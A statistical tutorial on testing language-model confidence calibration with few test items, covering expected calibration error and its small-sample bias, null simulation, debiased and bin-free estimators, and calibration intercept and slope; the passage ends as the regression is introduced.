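# Testing whether a language model's confidence is calibrated when there are few test items

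## What calibration means and what a test of it asks

A language model that answers a question can also give a probability that the answer is right. The model is calibrated if these probabilities match how often it is right, so that 80% of the answers it gives at 80% confidence are correct. Meteorologists were checking probability forecasts against the weather by 1950, and medical researchers now make the same check on formulas that estimate a patient's risk of disease. A system can use a language model's confidence, if it is reliable, to decide when to pass a question to a stronger model, ask a human or decline to answer. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) gives these uses as the reason for measuring it. Often only a few dozen or a few hundred test questions are available to check whether the confidence is reliable enough for these uses.

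### Items, confidence and correctness

Each test item provides one piece of evidence, made up of a question, the model's answer, its confidence and a mark of right or wrong. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026) observe in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* that the standard measures of calibration need only the confidence and the mark, and that most benchmarks already supply both. The mark is easy to define when a question has one correct answer. Evaluators compare the answer with a key, run unit tests on code or check the final number of a calculation. For essays and other open-ended text, there is no agreed definition of either the mark or the confidence, and calibration cannot be tested until both are defined.

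An evaluator can measure a language model's confidence in several ways. The model produces text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns a probability to each one. On a multiple-choice question, the evaluator can read the probabilities of the letters A to D, rescale them to add up to 1, and take the value for the chosen letter. For a longer answer, the evaluator multiplies the token probabilities together, usually with a correction for length, since otherwise every long answer looks improbable. Many companies do not expose these probabilities, so a common alternative is to ask the model to state its confidence as a percentage. The evaluator can also ask the model the same question many times and use the share of samples that agree on the answer.

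These sources of confidence disagree, and their ranking by calibration varies. In *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs*, Terranova, Birch and Ross (2026) gave models 1,000 multiple-choice questions in each of seven languages. Token probabilities were the best calibrated, followed by agreement among samples, verbal hedges such as "probably", and stated percentages. But in *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, Kim and Kang (2026) showed that such a ranking can depend on how confidence is measured. Using five open models and four question sets, they kept every answer, stated percentage and grade the same and changed only the text placed before the answer when measuring its token probability. Average token confidence went from 0.149 to 0.732. In 8 of the 20 combinations of model and question set, the change reversed whether token probabilities or stated percentages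 looked better calibrated. A finding about calibration therefore applies to a model together with the method used to extract its confidence.

Evaluators also have to decide what to do with answers that lack a usable confidence number, since a few of them can affect the result when the test has so few items. ffrench-Constant and colleagues recorded each refusal as a randomly chosen option with 25% confidence, because leaving refusals out would make the models that refuse hard questions most often look better than they are. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026), an audit of question-answering models, left out answers without a usable number, which removed 4 of 122 in one condition.

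### Calibration, accuracy and ranking

A model is calibrated if, for every confidence value p that it uses, the proportion of right answers among all its answers with confidence p is p. In symbols, P(right | confidence = p) = p. "All its answers" means its answers to the whole population of questions from which the test set is a sample. The calibration curve plots the true share of right answers at each level of confidence, and for a calibrated model it lies on the diagonal. The model is overconfident where the curve is below the diagonal and underconfident where it is above.

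The table below gives an invented data set, the 100-item example, in which a model used only four levels of confidence.

| Confidence | Items | Right | Share right | Right answers expected under calibration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 20 | 13 | 65% | 12 |
| 0.80 | 30 | 22 | 73% | 24 |
| 0.90 | 30 | 22 | 73% | 27 |
| 0.95 | 20 | 20 | 100% | 19 |
| All | 100 | 77 | 77% | 82 |

Accuracy is 77% and mean confidence is 82%, so the model looks overconfident by five points. The gap comes mainly from the answers given at 0.90 confidence. Answers given at 0.60 and 0.95 were correct slightly more often than their stated confidence.

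Calibration is separate from accuracy. A model that guesses at random among four options and reports 25% confidence each time is perfectly calibrated but useless. Calibration is also separate from the ability to rank right answers above wrong ones, which researchers measure with the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. Halving every confidence in the 100-item example would leave the AUROC unchanged but lower mean confidence to 41%, against an accuracy of 77%. Calibration and ranking are easy to confuse. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense motivate calibration with two models that are both right 90% of the time, one of which reports lower confidence when it is wrong. Strictly, that difference is one of ranking, because a model that reports 90% for every answer and is right 90% of the time is calibrated even though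 its confidence doesn't distinguish right answers from wrong ones.

*Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?* (Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues, 2026) reports a case of ranking without calibration. ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra worked on 100 open conjectures in geometric analysis. Its mean stated probability of resolving a conjecture was 0.617, but the observed rate was 0.103. Even so, it more often than not gave a higher probability to the conjectures it resolved than to those it did not.

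The Brier score is the average squared difference between the confidence and the mark (1 for right, 0 for wrong). It rewards both properties at once, so a good score does not prove calibration. The random guesser at 25% has an expected Brier score of 0.1875. *ConfidenceBench* reports a much better (lower) score of 0.103 for Claude Opus 4.6 and describes it as the best calibrated of the fifteen models tested. Yet the model's average confidence was below its accuracy in all four categories of question, a miscalibration that the random guesser does not have.

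Calibration also varies with the questions. In *Frontier vision-language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits* (2026), the mean confidence of GPT-5.6 Sol was within 0.1 percentage points of its accuracy. In the question-answering audit, *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong*, the same model's stated confidence was about 98%, but its accuracy was about 82%. The direction of the error can vary too. When models had to name the author of a text, in *Frontier models need only one text* (2026), the Claude models were underconfident, while DeepSeek V4.1 Flash averaged 43% confidence at 5% accuracy. A result from one test set is weak evidence about calibration on another, so evaluators have to test it again on whatever small set they have.

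### Four levels of calibration

In *A calibration hierarchy for risk models was defined*, Van Calster, Nieboer and colleagues (2016) set out four increasingly strict levels of calibration for models that predict whether a patient has or will develop a disease. Their definitions also apply to language models if "the answer is right" replaces "the patient has the disease".

Mean calibration requires only that average confidence equal accuracy, so errors in opposite directions can cancel. If a model reports 95% confidence on half its answers and 65% on the other half, and is right 80% of the time on each half, it has mean calibration. But it is overconfident by 15 percentage points on the first half and underconfident by 15 on the second.

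Weak calibration adds a condition on how spread out the confidences are, and statisticians state it in log-odds. The log-odds of a probability p is log(p/(1−p)), using the natural logarithm. A confidence of 0.80 means odds of four to one, so its log-odds is log 4, or about 1.39; a confidence of 0.50 has log-odds 0, and 0.20 has −1.39. Log-odds have no upper or lower limit, so shifting or stretching them still gives valid probabilities when converted back, whereas adding 0.10 to a confidence of 0.95 gives an invalid probability of 1.05. Log-odds also separate confidences near certainty more widely, so the step from 0.90 to 0.99 is larger than the step from 0.50 to 0.90. Weak calibration holds when the log-odds match the outcomes without a shift (a calibration intercept of 0) or a stretch (a calibration slope of 1).

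Moderate calibration is calibration as ordinarily defined, P(right | confidence = p) = p at every level of confidence. Strong calibration requires the same match for every combination of the characteristics used in the prediction. For a language model, the nearest equivalent would be a match on every kind of question. Suppose a model reports 70% confidence on each question in a batch, half chemistry and half law, and gets 90% of the chemistry questions and 50% of the law questions right. It is moderately calibrated on the batch, but a lawyer who relied on the 70% would be badly misled. Van Calster and colleagues consider strong calibration a utopian goal because it requires a fully correct model, and they recommend aiming for moderate calibration.

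Each level of calibration implies the ones before it. The calibration intercept and slope test weak calibration, which is one level below moderate calibration, the ordinary definition. A wrong intercept or slope therefore rules out moderate calibration, but even when both are right, the calibration curve may still bend away from the diagonal. Van Calster and colleagues showed this with 10,000 simulated patients by fitting a model to a blood marker when the true risk depended on the marker's logarithm. The intercept and slope were perfect, but the curve was not. Flexible curves could reveal the bend, but they are unstable in small samples, so Van Calster, McLernon and colleagues (2019), in *Calibration*, accept the intercept and slope alone as a defensible choice there.

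### How large, whether chance, and whether it matters

Discussions of calibration tend to mix up how large the miscalibration is, whether it could have arisen by chance, and how it affects a decision. In the 100-item example, the miscalibration is five points on average. Expected calibration error (ECE), the usual measure in AI research, also describes size, as the average gap between confidence and accuracy over bins. *Goodness-of-Fit Tests and Calibration Machine-Learning Algorithms* (2026) points out that such a number gives the size of the error but does not show whether random variation in a finite sample could have produced it.

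When there are few test items, random variation can make even a perfectly calibrated model look miscalibrated. *Recipes for Calibration Checks in Safety-Critical Applications* (2026) plots repeated draws from a perfectly calibrated model, and at a sample size of 10 some of the curves lie entirely on one side of the diagonal. A hypothesis test compares the data with what such a model would produce. The null hypothesis is that the model being tested is calibrated, and the p-value is the probability, if that is true, of a result at least as far from expectation as the one observed. At the conventional 5% level, an evaluator rejects the null hypothesis when the p-value is below 0.05.

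Suppose a model gives ten answers, each with 80% confidence. Under the null hypothesis, each answer has a 0.80 probability of being right, independently of the others. The expected score is eight, but a calibrated model gets exactly eight right only 30% of the time. If the model scores six, the p-value is 0.23, because a calibrated model lands at least two away from eight (six or fewer, or all ten) in 23% of such sets. If it scores five, the p-value is 0.03 and the evaluator rejects the null hypothesis. The size of a test is how often it rejects a calibrated model, which here is about 3%, the chance of scoring five or fewer. Power is how often the test rejects a model that is miscalibrated by a stated amount. Against a model that reports 80% confidence but is right 60% of the time, the power is 37%, so nearly two tests in three would miss an overconfidence of twenty points. The test cannot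 detect underconfidence, since even ten out of ten has a p-value of 0.23. A high p-value from a small set is therefore poor evidence that a model is calibrated.

Van Calster and colleagues hold that confidence intervals are far more important in practice than a test, though the two are closely related. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) explain in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* that a two-sided test at the 5% level rejects a value exactly when the matching 95% interval excludes it. The interval therefore gives the test's result and also shows which sizes of error remain plausible. Both have the same faults if the approximation behind them fails in small samples.

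Whether a calibration error matters depends on the threshold at which someone acts, so a test or an interval alone can't settle it. In the 100-item example, a user who accepts any answer with a better than even chance of being right accepts all 100. Correcting the confidences wouldn't change that if the shares in the table are the true ones, since every group was right more than half the time. But a user who needs an 80% chance accepts the answers at 0.90, of which only 73% were right. Van Calster, McLernon and colleagues give a larger example from a study of two million British patients. Two formulas for the ten-year risk of heart disease ranked patients almost equally well, with AUROCs of 0.771 and 0.776. The first was well calibrated, but the second overestimated risk. At the customary threshold of 20% risk, the first selected 110 of every 1,000 men for treatment and the second selected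 206.

Van Calster and colleagues proved that decisions based on a moderately calibrated model do at least as well, on average, as treating everyone or treating no one, once the harm of a needless treatment is weighed against the benefit of a needed one. Weak calibration doesn't guarantee this, so a model can pass a test of intercept and slope and still lead to harmful decisions at a particular threshold.

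### Why the sets are small, and who reports calibration

Older benchmarks have thousands of questions, and current models answer most of them correctly. Harder questions need experts, who are expensive. Bowyer and colleagues describe a shift towards specialised benchmarks with tens to hundreds of items per task, and cite a set of 510 annotated legal contracts that cost an estimated $2 million. For *TheoPhysEval*, Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) collected 50 problems from theoretical physicists. Each had to be relevant to current research, hard to guess, easy to verify and absent from the literature, which ruled out any result that the contributor planned to publish soon. The best agent solved 49 of the 50, and a single error gives very little evidence for judging overconfidence.

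Keeping test questions secret also limits their number. Once questions are public, models may learn the answers in training. According to *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (2026), OpenAI stopped reporting results on a well-known programming benchmark in February 2026, after an audit found material faults in 59.4% of the 138 problems it examined and evidence that models had memorised the solutions. *ExpertCrowd-SWE* offers a replacement with 100 tasks written by engineers who know the code, 76 of them held out. *ConfidenceBench* has 200 private questions, all written by one person, with 50 in each category. It ran every model three times, which shows how stable the answers are but adds no new questions.

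Reports on new models seldom mention calibration. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense reviewed the public documents for nine recent releases, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3.5 Flash and DeepSeek V3.2. All nine give results on dozens of benchmarks, but none reports calibration. The GPT-4 report did include it, but later releases dropped the practice. They present the review as an illustration and say they may have missed isolated cases.

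Calibration reporting is better outside the developers' own documents. The leaderboard for Scale Labs' *Humanity's Last Exam*, a set of 2,500 expert-written questions, gives a calibration error computed from stated confidence for 53 of its 55 entries, with values from 20 to 89 on a scale of 100. It gives a margin of error for every accuracy but for none of the calibration errors. This omission matters little with 2,500 questions, but with 100, a reader could not tell whether a high calibration error reflected miscalibration or chance.

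## What binned calibration error reports on a small test set

To compute expected calibration error, an evaluator divides the range from 0 to 1 into bins and puts each answer in the bin that contains its confidence. Each bin then has a mean confidence and a share of right answers. ECE is the average absolute gap between the two, weighted by the number of items in each bin:

ECE = Σ (n_b / n) × |acc_b − conf_b|

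Here n is the number of items, n_b the number in bin b, acc_b the share of right answers in that bin and conf_b its mean confidence. A common variant squares the gaps before averaging them and takes the square root at the end:

RMS calibration error = √( Σ (n_b / n) × (acc_b − conf_b)² )

*Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models* (Matta, Naphade and Zou, 2026) gives this root-mean-square (RMS) version with 20 equal-width bins and cites *Humanity's Last Exam* as a benchmark that reports it. Squaring gives large gaps more weight, so the RMS version is never lower than ECE on the same bins.

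ECE can be computed from counts, because a bin's gap multiplied by its number of items is the difference between the actual and expected number of right answers. In the 100-item example, with each confidence value in its own bin, the model got 13, 22, 22 and 20 answers right, where calibration predicts 12, 24, 27 and 19. The differences are 1, 2, 5 and 1, which add up to 9, so ECE is 9/100, or 0.09. The RMS version is 0.103. If the answers at 0.90 and 0.95 share a bin, the model got 42 right in that bin against an expected 46, and ECE falls to 0.07. With all 100 answers in a single bin, ECE is 0.05, the difference between mean confidence and accuracy.

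Evaluators usually take 10, 15 or 20 bins, but Kängsepp, Valk and Kull (2022), in *On the Usefulness of the Fit-on-the-Test View*, note that there is no consensus on how many bins to use or where to place them. When models state round percentages, the result can also depend on which edge each bin includes. Kim and Kang use ten equal-width bins that include their lower edge, which puts 0.90 and 0.95 together and gives a calibration error of 0.07 for the example. Ten bins that include their upper edge would separate the two values and give 0.09. *Metrics of Calibration for Probabilistic Predictions* warns that because such a choice is fairly arbitrary, an analyst can fudge results, deliberately or not.

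### Why a calibrated model scores above zero

Suppose the model in the example were perfectly calibrated. Of its 20 answers at 0.60 confidence, 12 would be right on average, but on any one test set the number might be 10 or 15. In a bin of n_b answers at confidence p_b, the number of right answers has mean n_b p_b and standard deviation √(n_b p_b (1 − p_b)). ECE uses the absolute difference between accuracy and confidence in each bin, so a surplus in one bin can't offset a shortfall in another, and every bin raises the ECE unless its number of right answers is exactly n_b p_b.

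The average contribution follows from the normal approximation to the binomial distribution. A normal variable lies on average √(2/π), or about 0.80, standard deviations from its mean. Adding up the bins and dividing by n gives

expected ECE under calibration ≈ √(2/π) × Σ √(n_b p_b (1 − p_b)) / n

The table applies this to the example, with differences measured in numbers of right answers.

| Confidence | Items | Observed difference | Standard deviation under calibration | Average difference under calibration |
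|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 20 | 1 | 2.19 | 1.75 |
| 0.80 | 30 | 2 | 2.19 | 1.75 |
| 0.90 | 30 | 5 | 1.64 | 1.31 |
| 0.95 | 20 | 1 | 0.97 | 0.78 |
| Sum | 100 | 9 | | 5.59 |

A perfectly calibrated model with these confidences would therefore have an ECE of about 0.056 on average, or 0.054 by the exact binomial calculation. Its ECE would be zero in only about 3 out of 1,000 test sets. We would expect chance alone to produce more than half of the observed 0.09.

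This floor on the expected ECE shrinks in proportion to 1/√n if the mix of confidences stays the same, because each standard deviation in the formula grows with √n while the divisor grows with n. For the mix in the example, the expected ECE is 0.079 at 50 items, 0.025 at 500 and 0.011 at 2,500. An ECE of 0.05 would therefore be unremarkable on 100 items but strong evidence of miscalibration on 2,500.

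Using more bins raises the expected ECE of a calibrated model, because each bin has fewer items to average over. The next table gives this expected ECE when the model's confidences are all close to 0.80 and each bin has the same number of items.

| Items | 5 bins | 10 bins | 20 bins |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.070 | 0.097 | 0.131 |
| 200 | 0.050 | 0.070 | 0.097 |
| 500 | 0.032 | 0.045 | 0.063 |
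| 1,000 | 0.023 | 0.032 | 0.045 |

The values depend only on the number of items per bin, so the same numbers recur along the diagonals. Equal-width bins often do better than their number suggests, because models tend to use only part of the confidence scale and empty bins add nothing to the calibration error. In the example, at most four of the ten equal-width bins contain any items.

The RMS version has the same problem. For a calibrated model, the expected value of its square, the weighted average of squared gaps, is Σ p_b (1 − p_b) / n, summed over the occupied bins. That is 0.0054 in the example, and its square root is 0.073. Chatterjee and Barber (2026), in *A Ranking Approach for Measuring Calibration*, proved that the bias of this squared error is at most the number of bins divided by the number of items. For a calibrated model with confidences spread evenly from 0 to 1, the bias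 is about a sixth of that bound. With 10 bins and 100 items, such a model would have an average squared error of 0.017, or about 0.13 on the RMS scale.

Subtracting the floor from the measured error (0.09 − 0.056 = 0.034) does not reliably give the true error, because the bias varies with how miscalibrated the model is. Roelofs, Cain and colleagues (2022), in *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation*, simulated data with known calibration curves and compared each estimate with the truth. The bias was most severe for perfectly calibrated models. They call this paradoxical, but it follows from taking the absolute value of each bin's gap. When a bin's true gap is zero, chance can only add to the measured gap, by 0.80 standard deviations on average. When the true gap is two standard deviations, chance almost never changes its sign, so upward and downward errors nearly cancel and the average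 excess is about 0.02 standard deviations. Subtracting the full floor would therefore make a badly miscalibrated model look better than it is.

Kängsepp and colleagues describe the bias as a form of overfitting. They proved that computing ECE is the same as fitting a piecewise calibration curve to the test data, with each piece parallel to the diagonal, and then measuring the curve's distance from the diagonal. The curve fits chance fluctuations in the marks as well as real miscalibration, and it fits the fluctuations more closely when it has more pieces.

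### Null simulation

The expected value under calibration helps a reader interpret an ECE, but a test needs the whole distribution. An evaluator can get it from null simulation, which means drawing artificial right and wrong marks from the stated confidences:

1. Fix the bins and compute ECE on the real marks.
2. Give each item an artificial mark, right with probability equal to its confidence and independent of the other items.
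3. Compute ECE on the artificial marks, with the same confidences and bins.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 several thousand times.
5. Count the artificial sets with an ECE at least as high as the real one, add one, and divide by the number of artificial sets plus one. The result is the p-value.

The test follows almost directly from the definition of calibration. *Calibration through the Lens of Indistinguishability* (Gopalan and Hu, 2025) shows that a model is perfectly calibrated exactly when pairs of confidence and real mark have the same distribution as pairs of confidence and artificial mark. Under the null hypothesis that the model is perfectly calibrated, the real ECE therefore comes from the same distribution as the artificial ones, and it lands among the highest 5% at most 5% of the time. This holds for any number of bins, and for 30 items as well as for 3,000. The test doesn't require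 a normal approximation, but the items must be independent of one another.

The 100-item example is small enough to calculate the p-value exactly, without simulation. A calibrated model with these confidences would have an ECE at or above the observed 0.09 in 9.6% of test sets, so the p-value is 0.096 and the test does not reject calibration at the 5% level. An observed ECE of 0.10 would have led to rejection, because a calibrated model reaches that value in only 4.8% of test sets. If the items with confidences 0.90 and 0.95 are put in one bin, the observed ECE falls to 0.07 and the p-value rises to 0.23.

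ECE can serve as a valid test statistic despite its bias, because the artificial sets it is compared against have the same bias. The false alarms come from reading the number without a reference distribution, not from binning itself. Kängsepp and colleagues trace calibration tests based on binning to 2019 work by Vaicenavicius and others, but evaluation reports seldom include a reference distribution with the ECE.

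To keep the test valid, the evaluator has to choose the bins before looking at the marks, since trying several sets of bins and reporting the lowest p-value would raise the false alarm rate above 5%. If a rule uses the marks to set the bins, as some of the repairs below do, the simulation has to apply that rule again to each artificial set.

Validity says nothing about which errors the test will catch. That depends heavily on the bins.

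### Cancellation and the number of bins

Using few bins keeps the floor low but can hide real miscalibration. ECE compares only the average confidence in a bin with the accuracy there, so overconfidence at one level can cancel underconfidence at another. The example's ECE fell from 0.09 to 0.07 when two confidence values shared a bin because a surplus of one right answer at 0.95 offset part of the shortfall of five at 0.90. In the earlier case of a model that is overconfident by 15 points on half its answers and underconfident by 15 on the other half, ECE is 0.15 with the halves in separate bins and zero with both in a single bin, however many items there are.

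Chatterjee and Barber constructed a harder case, in which the calibration curve jumps between 20 points above the diagonal and 20 points below it, 25 times over the range of confidences. The true RMS error is 0.20. With five bins, the binned version can't exceed 0.09 even with unlimited data, because each bin averages over several jumps. A language model's calibration curve is unlikely to behave like this, and no test set of 100 items could reveal it if it did. A more realistic problem is a smooth curve that crosses the diagonal inside a wide bin, for instance at the top of the scale, where many models put most of their answers.

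The number of bins therefore sets a balance between two errors. Kipnis (2026), in *Why Constants Matter in Distribution Testing*, worked out the balance exactly for a related problem, models that predict a continuous quantity such as a temperature. Each outcome there converts to a number between 0 and 1, and these numbers are spread evenly if the model is calibrated. The test divides the range into equal bins and checks whether the counts are too uneven. Suppose the evaluator wants the rates of false alarms and of misses to add up to at most R. The largest usable number of bins is then about

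n² ε⁴ / (8 z²)

where ε measures how far the true distribution departs from an even spread and z is the point that a standard normal variable exceeds with probability R/2. Kipnis gives an example with 5,000 observations, a departure of 0.127 that oscillates 50 times across the range, and R = 0.10. The formula allows 303 bins. In simulations, tests with far fewer bins missed the oscillation because it cancelled inside them, and tests with far more lost it in noise.

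The limit on the number of bins grows with the square of n, so it shrinks quickly as the test set gets smaller. For the same departure and 100 observations, the formula gives about an eighth of a bin, so no choice of bins would detect the departure at that risk. The formula assumes many bins and counts of continuous outcomes, so evaluators can't use it to choose the number of bins for ECE. But small samples also limit binning when answers are marked right or wrong. If a model is calibrated, the accuracy of a bin of 20 answers at 80% confidence has a standard deviation of nine percentage points, so a gap of 15 points would be within two standard deviations. Splitting 100 items into five bins of that size already leaves barely enough answers in each bin to be informative.

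Kängsepp and colleagues propose choosing the number of bins by cross-validation, which is possible because ECE amounts to fitting a curve. The evaluator fits the curve on part of the test set with different numbers of bins, then keeps the number that best predicts the marks in the rest.

### Repairs to the estimate

The simplest way to reduce the bias directly is to replace equal-width bins with equal-mass bins, which hold equal numbers of items. Roelofs and colleagues found lower bias with equal-mass bins for every binned estimator they tried. Equal-mass bins are harder to form from stated percentages, because several answers can have the same confidence. The 100-item example splits into two bins of 50, with an ECE of 0.05. Four bins of 25, however, would have to divide the 30 answers at 0.80 between two bins, and the result would depend on the order of the items in the file.

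Roelofs and colleagues also propose a rule for choosing the number of bins, the monotone sweep. It assumes that the true calibration curve rises, so that answers given with more confidence are right more often. The evaluator increases the number of equal-mass bins as long as accuracy rises from each bin to the next, and treats a fall as a sign that the bins have become too small. The assumption is reasonable for many models, but it fails for a model whose confidence ranks its answers badly. In their comparison, the sweep was more accurate for miscalibrated models, and a debiased estimator was more accurate for perfectly calibrated ones. An evaluator who doesn't know whether a model is calibrated therefore can't use this comparison to choose between them.

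Debiasing corrects the squared error. An item's residual is its mark (1 or 0) minus its confidence. A bin's average gap is the mean of its residuals, so squaring the gap multiplies each residual by every other and by itself. For a calibrated model with independent items, the products of different residuals average zero, but the product of a residual with itself is always positive, which biases the squared error upward. The debiased estimator leaves out these squares and averages only over pairs of different items. In the 100-item example with four bins, it gives a squared error of 0.0042 instead of 0.0107, or 0.065 instead of 0.103 on the RMS scale. The estimate can be negative for a nearly calibrated model, and evaluators then usually report zero.

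Sun, Chaudhari and colleagues (2026), in *A Confidence Interval for the ℓ2 Expected Calibration Error*, built an interval around this debiased estimate. The estimate's error shrinks with 1/√n when the model is miscalibrated, but it shrinks faster when the model is calibrated, and the spread then follows a different formula. Their interval accounts for both cases and includes zero whenever the estimate falls below a cutoff derived from the calibrated case. If the interval includes zero, the test data do not distinguish the model from a calibrated one. In the example, the standard deviation of the debiased estimate under calibration is 0.0044, which puts a 5% cutoff at about 0.0073. The estimate of 0.0042 is well below it, in agreement with the null simulation.

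That agreement does not support using the interval on 100 items. Its coverage is guaranteed only if the calibration curve is smooth, and only as the number of items and the number of bins both become large, which four bins are far from satisfying. Sun and colleagues also report that the bootstrap, which resamples the test items with replacement and is a common source of error bars for ECE, covers the true value too rarely in finite samples, especially when the calibration error is small. For plain ECE, one reason is that each resample starts from the observed gaps, which already contain chance error, and adds more. Sun and colleagues also note that the squared error differs from the statistic of the Hosmer–Lemeshow test, an older test from medical statistics, mainly in how it weights the bins.

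Chatterjee and Barber's estimator, rankECE, uses no bins. It sorts the items by confidence, multiplies each item's residual by the next item's, sums the products and divides by n. Neighbouring items have nearly the same confidence, so if the model is overconfident at that level, both residuals tend to be negative and their product positive. If the model is calibrated, the products average zero. The expected value of rankECE never exceeds the true squared calibration error, and with four or more items it is zero only if the model is perfectly calibrated. Binned ECE lacks this second property because errors in opposite directions within a bin can cancel.

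Researchers measured the calibration of four sentiment classifiers, which predict whether a review is positive, on repeated samples of 100 to 10,000 reviews. On average, rankECE was closer to the reference value than the binned estimates were. Using ten bins worked well for two of the classifiers but inconsistently for the other two. Using one bin for every 20 reviews produced estimates that were too high at every sample size.

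An estimate that is right on average can still be imprecise on one small test set. The paper also turns rankECE into a test and gives formulas for how large an error the test needs to reject calibration. For 100 items with confidences spread as in the example, the version that relies on a normal approximation rejects when rankECE exceeds about 0.024, an RMS error of 0.16. The version with a guarantee at every sample size rejects above about 0.08, an RMS error of 0.29. The debiased estimate with four bins had a lower cutoff of 0.0073, an RMS error of 0.085, because it averages over the 1,250 pairs within the bins, while rankECE averages over only the 99 pairs of neighbours. The basic definition of rankECE also assumes that no two confidences are equal, so stated percentages require an extended version.

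*V-ECE* (Berta, Braun and colleagues, 2026) estimates the error by trying to correct it. The evaluator splits the test set into five parts and adjusts the confidences in each part with a recalibration function fitted on the other four. If the function lowers an item's confidence, the item contributes its original confidence minus its mark, and if the function raises it, the item contributes its mark minus its original confidence. The estimate is the average of these contributions over all five parts.

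In the example, a function that lowered every confidence would give (82 − 77)/100 = 0.05. A function that lowered 0.80 and 0.90 and raised 0.60 and 0.95 would give 0.09, which is the four-bin ECE. Ordinary ECE is the same calculation with each bin's direction chosen from that bin's own marks, so no bin can lower the estimate. In V-ECE, the direction comes from other items, and a wrong direction lowers the estimate. On average, the V-ECE estimate can't exceed the true calibration error at any sample size, at least before negative estimates are rounded up to zero.

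To compare estimators, Berta and colleagues took the confidences of 176 real two-class models and drew new labels from known calibration curves. Most estimators that fit their curve to the evaluation items overestimated calibration error in 69% to 98% of draws, compared with 13% to 34% for the variants of V-ECE. For the ordinary absolute error, the default V-ECE was statistically tied in accuracy with plain ECE using 15 equal-mass bins. The test sets had between 915 and 10,177 items, so the results don't show how V-ECE performs on 100. A function fitted to 80 items will often get the direction of miscalibration wrong, so V-ECE's most likely error is to report too little of it.

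All of these repairs depend on assumptions. Chatterjee and Barber restate a proof that any estimator of the squared error is biased on some population by an amount that does not shrink as the test set grows. Such populations have very irregular calibration curves, and each repair excludes them by assuming that the curve is smooth, that it rises, or that a particular kind of function can fit it. A repaired estimate is also still a single number, so an evaluator needs either an interval that is valid at that sample size or a null simulation to tell whether chance could have produced it. The simulation works with any of these estimators in place of ECE.

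### How much it matters for language models

Sabir, Kängsepp and Sharma (2026), in *The Confidence Trap*, measured how sample size affects ECE. They used WinoBias, a set of sentences in which a pronoun refers to a person in some occupation, and took the probability a model gives to "he" or "she" as its confidence. They counted an answer as right if it matched the pronoun human annotators expected. From 771 sentences, they drew 100 random subsets of each sample size they tested and computed the ECE of DeepSeek-8B, an open model with eight billion parameters, on each subset.

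| Items | Mean ECE | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.263 | 0.038 |
| 100 | 0.252 | 0.026 |
| 150 | 0.243 | 0.018 |
| 250 | 0.242 | 0.015 |
| 500 | 0.240 | 0.008 |

ECE falls as the subsets grow, as the theory predicts, but only by 0.023 between 50 and 500 items. The drop is small probably because the model is so badly miscalibrated that, in most bins, chance can't reverse the sign of the gap between confidence and accuracy. At 50 items, the spread between subsets is a bigger problem than the bias, since two evaluators with different subsets could easily report 0.22 and 0.30. The standard deviation at 500 items understates the variation to expect on new data, because subsets of 500 drawn from the same 771 sentences share most of their items. Correcting for that overlap raises it to about 0.013.

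Kim and Kang found that the choice of estimator made little difference to their comparison of stated confidence with token probabilities. Replacing ten-bin expected calibration error (ECE) with any of three estimators that do not use fixed bins changed the difference in ECE between stated confidence and token probabilities by 0.027 or less on average, and by 0.092 at most. Changing the text before the answer changed that difference by 0.287, and it reversed the comparison in the same number of cases with 5, 10, 15, 20, 30 or 50 bins.

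Their conditions suited ECE. Each combination of model and question set had between 734 and 1,155 items. With that many items and ten bins, a calibrated model has an expected ECE of around 0.03, while the average ECEs they measured ran from about 0.30 to 0.43. Some of the bias also cancels when one ECE is subtracted from another on the same answers. Matta and colleagues found similarly large errors when they tested an open Qwen model on 1,500 factual questions. Three sources of confidence had RMS errors of 0.251, 0.700 and 0.778, whereas a calibrated model would average less than 0.06 with 20 bins and that many questions.

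When the miscalibration is that large, neither the choice of bins nor the bias can change the conclusion. Both matter more in the 100-item example, where the ECE of 0.09 is less than twice what a calibrated model would average, and moving one bin edge changes the p-value from 0.10 to 0.23.

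## Fitting and testing the calibration intercept and slope

An evaluator can test calibration without bins by fitting a two-parameter curve to the confidences and marks. The fit uses the exact value of each confidence, so the result does not depend on where bin edges fall. The curve also shows whether the model is overconfident or underconfident, because the two errors move it to opposite sides of the diagonal. ECE does not show this, since confidence that is five points too high adds the same amount to ECE as confidence that is five points too low.

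### From Cox to clinical validation

The statistician David Cox introduced the method in 1958 in "Two further applications of a model for binary regression", published in *Biometrika*. According to *T-Cal* (Lee, Huang and colleagues, 2023), Cox asked whether yes-or-no events had the probabilities that someone had stated for them, and proposed a score test in a logistic regression. Logistic regression is the standard way to relate a yes-or-no outcome to a numerical variable, and it works on the log-odds scale. Later researchers developed Cox's proposal into separate tests of the intercept and the slope.

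Stevens and Poppe (2019), in *Validation of clinical prediction models*, traced the term "calibration slope" through the medical literature. They found that Cox's 1958 paper, which did not use the word "calibration", called the slope a measure of "spread". A slope below 1 meant that the stated probabilities "vary too much", and a slope above 1 that they "do not vary enough". Stevens and Poppe could not establish where the modern name began, but they suspect that it came from recalibration, in which researchers use a fitted intercept and slope to adjust an existing risk formula to a new population.

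Medical researchers needed such adjustments because a formula developed on one group of patients often gives the wrong risks for another. Van Calster and colleagues describe a formula for predicting coronary artery disease in people with chest pain, developed on 5,677 patients at 18 European and American centres. On 4,888 patients in Innsbruck, its calibration intercept was −1.04 and its slope 0.63, so the predicted risks were too high overall and too extreme. Re-estimating the coefficients on the Innsbruck patients improved the calibration. In medicine, a slope below 1 is the usual sign of overfitting, in which a formula fits chance patterns in the data used to develop it. A language model's stated confidence has a different origin, so a slope below 1 shows that the confidence is too extreme but doesn't point to overfitting as the cause.

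### What the two numbers mean

The regression is

logit P(right) = a + b × logit(p)

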